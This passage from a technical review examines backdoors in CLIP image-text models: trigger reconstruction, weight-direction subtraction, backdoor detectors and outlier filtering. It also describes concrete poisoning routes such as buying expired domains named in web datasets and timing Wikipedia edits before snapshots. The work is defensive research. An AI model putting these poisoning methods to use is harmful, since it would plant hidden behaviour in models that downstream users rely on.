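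An ablation shows that the small batch was enough because of the reconstructed trigger. When Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and tuned the neurons with the faint change from the first step instead, BadCLIP's ASR was 54.3%, compared with 0.5% for the full method. Averaged over all six attacks, ASR was 53.2% without the reconstruction and 0.1% with it.

However, the InverTune experiments never varied the size or source of the clean set. The "one tenth" comparison reflects how much data each method was given, since CleanCLIP and PAR were not run on 50,000 pairs, nor InverTune on 5,000 images. The data was also not entirely arbitrary, because ImageNet supplied the list of possible targets and the test images as well, and the first step uses the class of each image. These results don't show whether the search for the target would still work with a few thousand X-rays or product photos.

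Running InverTune with 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images, both from ImageNet and from a collection of quite different pictures, while keeping everything else the same, would show which of its steps needs the larger set.

### Subtracting the trigger from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues, whose CleanCLIP results appear in an earlier section, also proposed a method of their own that treats the backdoor as a direction in the model's weights. Abdelraheem and colleagues take the suspect model, with weights θ_b, and train it a little more on triggered images paired with the attacker's target. The difference between the new and old weights estimates the direction, and subtracting a multiple of it should undo the backdoor:

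$$\hat{\tau} = \theta_{b+t}-\theta_b \qquad \theta_{\text{clean}} = \theta_b-\alpha\,\hat{\tau}$$

The method uses extra training to strengthen the backdoor, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. For example, if the extra training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and α is 2, the repaired weight is 0.50 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.44.

This works only if the direction contributes little to the model's ordinary ability. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that, in models fine-tuned for image classification, the clean and triggered parts of the weight change could be separated with little interference. Mixing clean examples into the triggered set made the result worse, so clean data don't help estimate the direction.

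The basic method requires the real trigger and the target. The group applied them to 1,500 CC3M pairs, and using more triggered pairs against BadNet brought no clear improvement. They chose α using another 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set, spread evenly over the classes. They describe the method as using less than 2% of the data that the clean-data defences need. That is true of the 1,500 pairs alone, but adding the 5,000 images brings the total to 6.5% of the 100,000 pairs they gave CleanCLIP.

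A defender would rarely have the trigger unless someone had already caught the attack, so Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried a version that reconstructs it with DECREE, an earlier detection method. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes the encoder produce nearly the same vector for every image. The defender adds this pattern to images, takes the ImageNet class the model predicts for them as the target, and uses the pattern and class to build substitute triggered pairs.

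| Encoder and attack | ASR, no cleaning | CleanCLIP, 100,000 pairs: ASR | CleanCLIP: CA | Real trigger: ASR | Real trigger: CA | Reconstructed: ASR | Reconstructed: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNet | 84.5% | 4.1% | 51.4% | 0.4% | 59.3% | 0.3% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 99.7% | 0.1% | 51.0% | 0.1% | 60.5% | 0.9% | 55.6% |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 93.1% | 0.0% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 60.1% | 0.6% | 56.9% |
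| ViT-L/14, BadNet | 99.9% | 1.4% | 69.0% | 0.1% | 74.2% | 15.3% | 74.3% |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 99.9% | 0.3% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 74.3% | 1.2% | 73.7% |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 99.8% | 0.1% | 70.6% | 0.2% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 100.0% | 73.6% | 70.6% | 0.1% | 72.7% | not possible | not possible |

*ImageNet results for subtracting the trigger direction. Clean accuracy before cleaning was 61–62% for ViT-B/32 and about 75% for ViT-L/14.*

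With the real trigger, subtraction matched or beat CleanCLIP on nearly every attack and kept several more points of accuracy. The benefit extended beyond ImageNet, the dataset on which the group had chosen α. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the ViT-B/32 model with the BadNet backdoor scored 63.8% before cleaning, 63.9% after subtraction and 48.4% after CleanCLIP. This is good evidence for the idea behind narrow repairs, because CleanCLIP lost about 15 points even with 100,000 pairs to help preserve the model's general ability.

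The reconstructed trigger gave less consistent results. Choosing α is also harder, because the real trigger keeps weakening after the reconstructed one has stopped working. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore increase α for about ten more steps, stopping early if clean accuracy falls below a set share of its starting value (90% for ViT-B/32 and 98% for ViT-L/14). A defender could follow this rule without seeing the real trigger but could not check whether it had worked. Abdelraheem and colleagues also don't state how many clean images the DECREE search used, so the total amount of data this version needs is unknown.

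### Finding triggers with a segmentation model

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) looks for the trigger in pictures instead of in the model. It uses FastSAM, which divides a picture into separate objects, as an independent check.

For each picture, the suspect CLIP model lists the objects it recognises. FastSAM looks for the same objects and marks the region where it finds each one, and CLIP then labels each region separately. A name becomes a suspected trigger if CLIP gave it to the whole picture but neither FastSAM nor the region labels support it. For example, if a dog photograph carries a patch whose target is "umbrella", CLIP might list "umbrella" and "dog", while FastSAM finds only a dog. As written, the algorithm outputs names, so it would reveal the attacker's target more directly than the patch.

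Hossain and colleagues report that this method found the trigger in 87% to 89% of triggered CC3M pictures and about 90% of triggered Flickr30k pictures. A second algorithm lists the other objects in the affected pictures, and the defender builds a fine-tuning set in which pairs about those objects are more common.

This "compact" set has as many pairs as Bansal and colleagues used, 100,000 for a model trained on CC3M and 250,000 for OpenAI's model. The fine-tuning also follows CleanCLIP's recipe, so only the mix of pairs changes. The new mix would probably not help much against the usual attacks, which put the trigger on randomly chosen pictures, because the affected objects would then mostly be ones that are common in the dataset.

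A more basic limitation is that the algorithms need pictures that contain the trigger, because they compare what CLIP and FastSAM find in a given picture. They therefore can't locate the trigger for someone who downloads a checkpoint and has only clean pictures.

Another use of segmentation avoids this problem by checking images as they arrive. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) proposes CLIPGuard, which finds the areas that most affect an image's CLIP vector, removes each candidate segment in turn, and measures how far the vector moves. It then paints over the likely trigger. The defender needs neither access to the model's weights nor data to retrain them, but has to set a sensitivity threshold for each dataset. The model keeps its backdoor, so every application that uses it would need the same filter.

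### Detecting whether a model has a backdoor

Detectors need far less data than CleanCLIP or PAR, and a defender who could show that a checkpoint was clean wouldn't need to repair it. However, each detector works on only some kinds of backdoor.

DECREE's search gives one such test, since a clean encoder should need a large pattern to make all images look alike. In Abdelraheem and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/32, the pattern's size was 14.7% of the maximum for the clean model, and 2.1%, 4.5% and 9.2% for models backdoored with BadNet, Blended and WaNet. The clean model's pattern was less than twice the size of WaNet's, although they describe the difference as an order of magnitude. The sizes are hard to interpret without a clean encoder of the same type to compare against, because the clean ViT-L/14 needed a pattern twice as large as the clean ViT-B/32. Earlier tests found that DECREE does not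 detect BadCLIP.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a detector for backdoors in the text encoder, where the trigger is a word or phrase. It would not find the image triggers in the cleaning experiments. Text triggers have the side effect of making the vectors for all the words in a caption nearly identical. AMDET inserts an artificial word vector into ordinary captions and adjusts it until it has the same effect, which should be easy if a trigger exists.

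The search needs 4,000 text prompts and no images. It also needs an "anchor", a model from the same family that the defender assumes is clean. Without the part of the loss that uses the anchor, the detector found none of the backdoored models. The source of the prompts mattered little, and the detector still found more than 92% of the backdoors with prompts written by ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 that they had fine-tuned on clean data. On average, 92% of the models it flagged had a backdoor, and it flagged 89% of the backdoored models. For CLIP models, the figures were about 87% and 91%. If the test included equal numbers of clean and backdoored CLIP models, AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean ones. Backdoored checkpoints are presumably much rarer in practice. If one in 100 were backdoored, only about one in 15 flagged models would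 have a backdoor.

All 3,600 models were trained for the study, but AMDET also searched OpenAI's official CLIP model. It found a word vector that made the encoder ignore the rest of the caption, although nobody is known to have planted a backdoor in that model. AMDET tries to exclude such natural backdoors by checking whether the loss around the vector forms a smooth bowl, as it tends to for planted ones. A looser version of this check raised the number of false alarms considerably.

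Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, address a third kind of backdoor. Their defender has paid a provider to adapt CLIP to a task by training a small network that adjusts the text prompts for each image. The provider can hide a backdoor in this network and leave both encoders untouched. For each candidate label c, the detector looks for a faint pattern δ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}\,l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

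where D is a set of clean images and l_c is the model's score for label c. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. If one label is much easier to reach than the rest, the detector reports a backdoor.

This took only 1,000 unlabelled images of subjects unrelated to the candidate labels. The detector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The 50 models appear to include four backdoored versions and one clean version for each of ten datasets, so flagging every model would have been 80% accurate. The three errors could be three missed backdoors out of 40 or three false alarms out of ten, which would have very different consequences for a user.

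Jindal and colleagues also repaired the models by fine-tuning them on correctly labeled images that carried the reconstructed pattern. Within a couple of steps, the ASR fell below 10% and clean accuracy stayed within one point. This is more evidence that repair takes little fine-tuning when the trigger is estimated well. However, they gave the detector a list of 50 labels that included the real target, which someone who downloads a general-purpose CLIP model would not have. They also prepared their own backdoored models, so none of these detectors has a measured error rate on public checkpoints of unknown history.

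### When the estimate is wrong

Sun and colleagues tested what happens if InverTune's first step picks the wrong label. They ran the other two steps on the BadCLIP model with the target "mushroom" as if the target were a different label.

| Assumed target | ASR after repair | CA after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 0.5% | 55.3% |
| Agaric (ranked second) | 1.0% | 55.7% |
| Maillot (ranked third) | 49.4% | 56.0% |
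| Cardigan (ranked fifth) | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| Bee (chosen at random) | 78.9% | 56.5% |

*The ASR before repair was 98.4% and clean accuracy was 58.3%.*

The repair still works if the defender assumes a label with nearly the same meaning as the backdoor's target, but assuming an unrelated label leaves most of the backdoor in place. Clean accuracy can't be used to detect this mistake, since it was highest after the worst repair. The defender could check how often the reconstructed trigger works, which should be rarely if no backdoor leads to the assumed label. On a clean model, it worked on less than 0.2% of images. Sun and colleagues don't report this rate for the wrong labels in the backdoored model, so it is unclear whether the check would catch the mistake.

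The same weakness applies to targets outside ImageNet's list, such as a brand or a person's name. Sun and colleagues argue that the list is broad enough to contain something similar, and cite the success with "agaric" as an example. They did not test a target outside the list, though; both labels in that example are on it.

Abdelraheem and colleagues accidentally identified the wrong target label when they reconstructed a trigger for the SIG attack. The backdoored model labelled the triggered images "television" instead of "banana". The clean model did too, so the label reflected an existing bias. They found the real target only by comparing the two models' scores and picking the class whose score had risen most. A defender can make this comparison for a tampered copy of OpenAI's model, but not for a checkpoint that has no clean original.

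A wrong target label may hurt subtraction less than it hurts InverTune, as long as the trigger is right. In a test on image classifiers, Abdelraheem and colleagues took the direction from one model and subtracted it from another with the same trigger but a different target. BadNet's ASR fell from 91.2% to 1.0% and Blended's from 99.9% to 5.1%, but removing Blended lowered accuracy by twelve points.

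A search that finds nothing can be as misleading as one that finds the wrong thing. InverTune failed to identify the target when only about 50 of the 500,000 pairs were poisoned, but that backdoor worked on only 1.3% of images. With about 250 poisoned pairs, the backdoor worked on 65.5% of images, and InverTune removed it. In that test, InverTune missed only backdoors that were too weak to matter much. DECREE's failure to detect BadCLIP is more worrying, because that backdoor works almost every time.

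Running InverTune on a clean model does little harm. It lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ResNet-50 from 59.7% to about 59%, while PAR lowered it by about five points in Singh and colleagues' test. A defender who can't tell whether a checkpoint is backdoored therefore risks less by trying InverTune's narrow repair than by trying PAR.

### When there are several backdoors

A narrow repair might remove one backdoor and miss another. Sun and colleagues planted several BadCLIP backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target. With two backdoors, one round of repair reduced the ASRs to 0.6% and 2.2%. With four, one round left three of them at 21% to 23%, and a second round brought all four below 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4% after the first round and to 54.8% after the second.

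The repair also affected backdoors other than the one whose trigger had been reconstructed, because the backdoors overlapped. In the model with two backdoors, the trigger reconstructed for "mushroom" also put "lemon" among the model's top three guesses for 78% of images. The two probably overlapped because the same kind of attack had produced both. A patch and a warp planted by different attackers might affect different neurons, but Sun and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

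Detection also gets harder with more triggers. When Wang and colleagues put up to five text triggers into a model, AMDET's detection rate stayed at about 80% or higher, compared with more than 90% for a single trigger. CLIP-Inspector flags a label whose score is at least two standard deviations above the average of all the labels. If the target labels all had the same high score and the other labels all had the same lower score, it would flag up to ten targets among 50 labels, but with eleven it would flag none.

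## Can someone who downloads an open checkpoint obtain and check such data?

Someone who downloads a checkpoint does not know whether it has a backdoor or which data would be safe for cleaning it. They can usually get enough data, since anyone can download millions of captioned images. It is much harder to show that a sample contains none of the attacker's images, and harder still to tell whether the cleaning worked.

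### Poisoned web data and tampered uploads

A developer can publish a backdoored model without knowing it. An attacker puts altered images on the web, the developer collects them along with millions of others, and training on them plants the backdoor. No clean version of these weights ever existed, so the user has no original to compare them with. If the developer trained on a public dataset, the user can download the same data, but it includes the poisoned images. If the developer kept the data private, as OpenAI did, the user can't inspect it.

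An attacker can also take a good public model, fine-tune it on data that include the poison, and upload the result. Bansal and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's model with this case in mind. A user who only wants OpenAI's model can get the clean original from OpenAI. The risk is greater when the attacker promises something the original lacks, such as better results on medical images. The user never sees the attacker's pairs, but is also unlikely to collect them by accident, because the attacker has no need to put them on the web. Leftover poison in the trusted set is therefore mainly a problem when the backdoor came from web data.

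Xun and colleagues consider a tampered checkpoint a more realistic threat than poisoned training data, because attackers can't guarantee that a large training set will include their pairs. Earlier work on web datasets casts doubt on that argument.

### How an attacker could poison a web dataset

Publishers of large image-caption datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it and it expires, anyone can buy the name and serve different pictures from the same addresses to people who download the dataset later.

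They checked which domains had expired by August 2022 and how many images an attacker could control by buying the best-value ones for $1,000.

| Dataset | Pairs | Images on expired domains | Share of images that $1,000 would buy | Such images in a random 250,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 200 |
| CC12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 300 |
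| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 125 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 250 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 25 |

*The last column is calculated from the one before it.*

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60 in 2023. People also still download such datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, recorded the requests to those domains, and counted at least 29 downloads a month of CC3M and 10 of LAION-400M.

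An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions in the published list, but can look for addresses whose captions already mention bananas and put a triggered photograph of a dog there. This produces the same kind of poisoned pair as in the laboratory experiments. The attacker needs to find enough suitable captions among the domains they can afford.

To test the attack, the group replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a ViT-B/32 model on it. The model gave one chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. In a similar test, the attack made an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These results show that an attacker who cannot change the captions can still affect a model trained at this scale. Because both attacks target a single image and use no trigger, the results do not show that 1,000 pairs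 would plant a working backdoor.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In CC3M, where they had the original images, one domain had both a new owner and changed images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed since the dataset's release. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. This makes large, crude attacks before late 2022 less likely, but a sample of this size could easily miss a few hundred poisoned images.

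### Is CC3M clean?

Bansal and colleagues cite this work in the same sentence in which they assume that their January 2022 copy of CC3M is clean. They later call the pairs they used for cleaning "verified to be clean", presumably meaning free of the poison they had added themselves. They also assume that victims have data from their own application. That is plausible for a company that wants to classify its own pictures, but few companies would have the 100,000 varied image-caption pairs used in the CleanCLIP experiments.

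Singh and colleagues argue instead that 250,000 clean pairs would be expensive, because the defender would have to either label the data or detect the poisoned pairs, which is difficult.

Later work supports their caution. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched CC3M for unusual pictures and found 798 similar images of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the dataset, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a number. Nobody is known to have planted them, but a repeated picture with a fixed caption can act like a backdoor trigger with a target.

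To see whether models had learned this link, the group searched for a pattern that would make a model match any picture to the cake caption. The recovered pattern worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images with their own CC3M model. The figure was 98.9% with OpenCLIP's released ResNet-50, which was trained on CC12M. Huang and colleagues conclude that a popular open model contains an unintentional backdoor. The evidence is suggestive, but such a search can also find patterns that a model responds to for other reasons. Using the cake pictures themselves as a trigger would be a more direct test.

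If a user tried to clean that OpenCLIP model with 250,000 random pairs from CC3M, the trusted set would include about 75 to 90 cake pictures, which would teach the model the same link again. These pictures probably had little effect on the published cleaning results, which measured other triggers, but they show that users can't assume CC3M is clean for every model.

### What hashes can and can't verify

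The maintainers of CC3M, CC12M and the main LAION datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most common download tool, img2dataset, now has an option to check the hashes and discard altered images.

This check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million CC3M images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Losing two thirds of the data would be a serious problem for someone training a model from scratch, but the remaining 1.1 million verified pairs are more than four times the 250,000 used for cleaning in the standard experiments.

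A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. An image that was already poisoned passes the check, as the birthday cakes probably would. The timing of the hash matters for datasets that take a long time to collect. COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some of the first domains had expired by the day it came out. An attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, so hashes computed that day would have been too late to exclude the attacker's images.

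Moderated sources have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but many datasets use its regular snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot will keep the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned this way without other countermeasures such as limits on editing. Checking the snapshot against its hash would not reveal the edit, because the hash is computed after the edit is included.

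### How much poison would a random sample contain?

If a share r of the training data is poisoned, a random sample of n pairs contains on average nr poisoned pairs. The chance that it contains none is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-r)^n \approx e^{-nr}$$

| Poisoning rate | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 250,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
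| 0.05% | 5 | 25 | 50 | 125 |

*Average number of poisoned pairs in the sample. The rates equal 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs in 3 million.*

Even at the lowest of these rates, a sample of 250,000 pairs has a 0.2% chance of being free of poison. A sample of 10,000 has a 78% chance, but with a sample of that size CleanCLIP left the BadNet trigger working on half of the images.

A random sample of the model's own training data should best preserve the model's accuracy because it is the most representative trusted set, but it contains the attacker's pairs at about the same rate as the full data. Pairs from another source are less likely to contain them. However, they lowered clean accuracy by several more points in the CleanCLIP tests with SBU Captions.

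The highest rate in the table could be enough to plant a new backdoor, let alone preserve an old one, since Singh and colleagues needed no higher rate to backdoor OpenAI's model with the striped patch. The danger is probably smaller at 0.01%, because the backdoor that Sun and colleagues planted at that rate hardly worked.

### Cleaning with some of the poison left in

The only direct test used a rate between these two. Singh and colleagues ran PAR with 50 triggered pictures left in the trusted set, or 0.02% of it. PAR tolerated some poison, but the Blended-Stripes backdoor, which it could otherwise remove, still worked on about one ImageNet picture in ten. In caption retrieval on COCO, the attack success rate (ASR) was 11.4% after cleaning, compared with 5.0% with a pure trusted set.

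Clean accuracy also ended nearly three points lower. Fifty pictures seem too few to cause this drop, and accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between repeated PAR runs on this attack, so the cause is unclear. The test used only one amount of poison and a trigger that PAR normally removes almost completely. The striped patch, which PAR only partly removed even with a pure trusted set, might survive much better if some of its pairs remained in that set.

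An experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that CleanCLIP also depends on pure data. They used its combined loss to train models from scratch on poisoned CC3M, with 1,500 poisoned pairs in 3 million. The backdoor was hardly weaker for three of the four attacks, with ASRs of 90.7% for BadNet, 99.2% for Blended and 88.4% for WaNet. Only the label-consistent attack failed. Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the same loss removed most of these backdoors. Training from scratch gives the model far more time to learn the trigger than a short fine-tuning run does, so the result doesn't show what a few leftover poisoned pairs would do in fine-tuning.

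Singh and colleagues also adapted SafeCLIP, a method that sorts data into safe and risky pairs during training, to fine-tune a model on poisoned data. On the Blended-Stripes backdoor, the fine-tuned model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 41% and a clean accuracy of only 39%. SafeCLIP is meant for training from scratch, so this is not a fair test of it, but the result offers little hope of cleaning a model without first finding clean data.

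### Filtering a web sample

A user could try to remove the poisoned pairs from a sample before cleaning with it. Checking whether captions match their images isn't reliable enough, since it missed many of the poisoned pairs when Bansal and colleagues tried it. They then trained a new model to unlearn the pairs this check caught, but the BadNet and Blended backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. They also looked for pairs whose similarity rose unusually early in training, which found 368 of 1,000 poisoned pairs. The remaining 632 kept the attack success rate at 98.5%.

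Huang and colleagues had much better results by looking at where the pictures lie in a backdoored model's vector space. Triggered pictures lie close together there, far from ordinary ones. In a random batch of about 1,000 pictures, there is usually at most one triggered picture if the poisoning rate is low. Its nearest neighbours are then ordinary pictures a long way off. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, measures this for a picture q:

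$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

NN is the set of the k nearest neighbours of q, and d is the distance from a picture to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If d is 0.9 for q and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. An ordinary picture is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, so it scores close to 1. A refined version called DAO also accounts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

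The group measured each score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Trigger | DAO, ResNet-50 | DAO, ViT-B/16 | Distance only, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Blended (a cartoon picture) | 99.9% | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
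| Label-consistent | 97.1% | 70.8% | 69.2% |

*AUC on CC3M models with 0.01% to 0.1% poisoned pairs. "Distance only" uses the distance to the k-th neighbour without comparing it with the neighbours' distances.*

The AUC limits how much poison could remain after filtering. If the AUC is A, then on average a share 1 − A of the clean pictures score higher than a poisoned one. A poisoned picture survives the removal of the top 10% only if about 10% of the clean pictures score higher. At most (1 − A)/0.1 of the poisoned pictures can meet that condition, or the average would exceed 1 − A. For the patch on ResNet-50, this gives 1.4%, so at most two of 125 poisoned pairs would survive. For the label-consistent attack, up to 37 could.

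Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of a poisoned CC3M that their filter ranked highest and trained a new model on the rest. The attack success rate was below 1% for all but two kinds of attack, for which it was slightly higher. Removing 5% was already enough for the various triggers. Clean accuracy hardly changed, partly because the filter also caught useless pictures, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available.

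The method needs a model that has learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues trained one on the suspect data, which took about 100 hours on one A100 GPU, and then scored the dataset in 15 minutes on four. A user with a backdoored checkpoint may already have such a model. They could use it to compute the vectors for a sample of web data, and any pictures with the trigger should stand out. Huang's group tested the filter on models they had trained themselves, so this use is untested. The effect of cleaning with a filtered trusted set is also untested.

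They also did not test BadCLIP, whose triggered pictures would be hard to recognise as outliers because they resemble real pictures of the target.

### Knowing when to stop

Even with a perfectly clean trusted set, a user can't tell when the backdoor is gone, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. The user can copy the settings that Singh and colleagues tuned on the striped patch, but they may work less well on a different backdoor.

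As a possible substitute, the user could plant a test backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, adjust the cleaning until it removes that backdoor, and then apply the same settings to the suspect model itself. This takes one more round of fine-tuning, on about 400,000 pairs for five epochs if it follows Singh and colleagues, plus a run for each setting tried. Their results give some indication of whether settings that remove one trigger also work on another.

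| Image encoder | PAR: striped patch | PAR: "Watermarked" text | CleanCLIP: striped patch | CleanCLIP: "Watermarked" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 50.1% | 37.3% | 86.8% | 62.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.0% | 17.0% | 84.5% | 83.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 30.9% | 56.8% | 87.6% |

*ASR on ImageNet after cleaning with CC3M pairs.*

In six of the eight cases, the striped patch was at least as hard to remove as the text, so a user who kept cleaning until the patch stopped working would probably have weakened the text as well. The exceptions are PAR on ViT-L/14 and CleanCLIP on SigLIP. On ViT-L/14, PAR removed the patch completely while the text still worked on 17% of images, so a user relying on the patch would have stopped too early. It would be safer to plant several different triggers and track the one that is hardest to remove. This would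 still be weak evidence about a backdoor learned during pretraining, because the test triggers would all be recent additions.

The filter could offer a more direct answer when the poison came from a public dataset. Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes by looking at the highest-scoring pictures. A user who did the same and found a patch repeated on dozens of unrelated pictures could paste it onto test images and measure the ASR before and after cleaning. This wouldn't work for a tampered upload, whose poisoned pairs are not in any public dataset, so the user would have to rely on methods that reconstruct the trigger from the model.

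### The cost of cleaning a model that was never poisoned

Most open checkpoints presumably have no backdoor, so most users who clean one as a precaution would lose accuracy and gain nothing. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR on OpenAI's original ResNet-50 model, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell by about five points, a net loss of about one in eleven of its correct answers. The share of COCO pictures with a correct caption among the model's top five fell from 72.8% to 70.0%.

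The user can't tell from the size of the loss whether there was a backdoor, because poisoned ResNet-50 models lost about as much. Whether PAR is worth running therefore depends on how likely the user thinks a backdoor is and how much harm it could do. If one checkpoint in 100 is backdoored, 99 of every 100 users who run PAR lose about five points for no benefit. That might be acceptable for a system that screens dangerous content, where an attacker has a clear motive, but is hard to justify for one that sorts holiday photos.

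Computing time is a much smaller obstacle. CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs for ten epochs, at 1.5 times the usual computation per step, takes less than a hundredth of the computation that Bansal and colleagues used to train their models on 3 million pairs for 64 epochs. PAR's standard run, with 250,000 pairs for ten epochs, does 2.5 times as much work as that CleanCLIP run. If Huang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, as Carlini and Terzis did, their 100 hours would suggest that PAR takes five or six hours on one A100 for a similar model. Tests on larger models need more computation, and Singh and colleagues used four to eight A100s. A laboratory and many companies can therefore afford to try ten settings, as long as they can compare the results.

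### A small firm and a laboratory

A firm that sells garden tools and has 4,000 photographs sorted into 40 product categories might download a CLIP model that someone has fine-tuned on shop pictures, and use it to sort new products. The most likely attack is a tampered upload. The firm's first option is to take the model that the uploader started from and fine-tune it on its own photographs, which avoids the suspect weights.

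If the firm prefers to download a checkpoint, its labelled photographs are a good trusted set for sorting products, since published methods have needed as few as 16 images per class. They are probably clean, because the firm took them itself. Photographs from outside sellers would be riskier, because a seller could add a trigger to many pictures in one category, and training on them would strengthen the link between the trigger and that category. The firm should hold back several hundred of its own photographs to measure accuracy after cleaning.

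The same photographs are not enough if customers will search the catalogue with free text. Pairing each photograph with its product title gives only 4,000 pairs, fewer than the smallest set in any of the CleanCLIP or PAR tests, and they cover a very narrow range of subjects. The firm would have to add public or synthetic pairs. If it used public ones, it would need to check hashes and filter the sample.

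A laboratory with a million licensed stock photographs and captions is better placed. It wants a general-purpose model and has downloaded one that another group trained on LAION. The picture agency delivered the files directly, so an attacker can't change them by buying a domain. The collection could contain poison only if the attacker had submitted pictures to the agency or the agency had taken them from the web. The laboratory could still run the set through the filter with the suspect model before using it, which should take less than half an hour on one A100 if the time grows in proportion to the data.

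A million pairs are too few to train a replacement, judging by the very weak model that Singh and colleagues trained on that many. They are more than enough for the published cleaning methods, so the laboratory could use 500,000 and keep the rest for testing. Stock photographs differ from the web pictures in LAION, so cleaning with them might reduce accuracy by a few points more than cleaning with LAION's own pairs. The laboratory could test this by filtering the LAION sample and then running PAR on the same model with each dataset.
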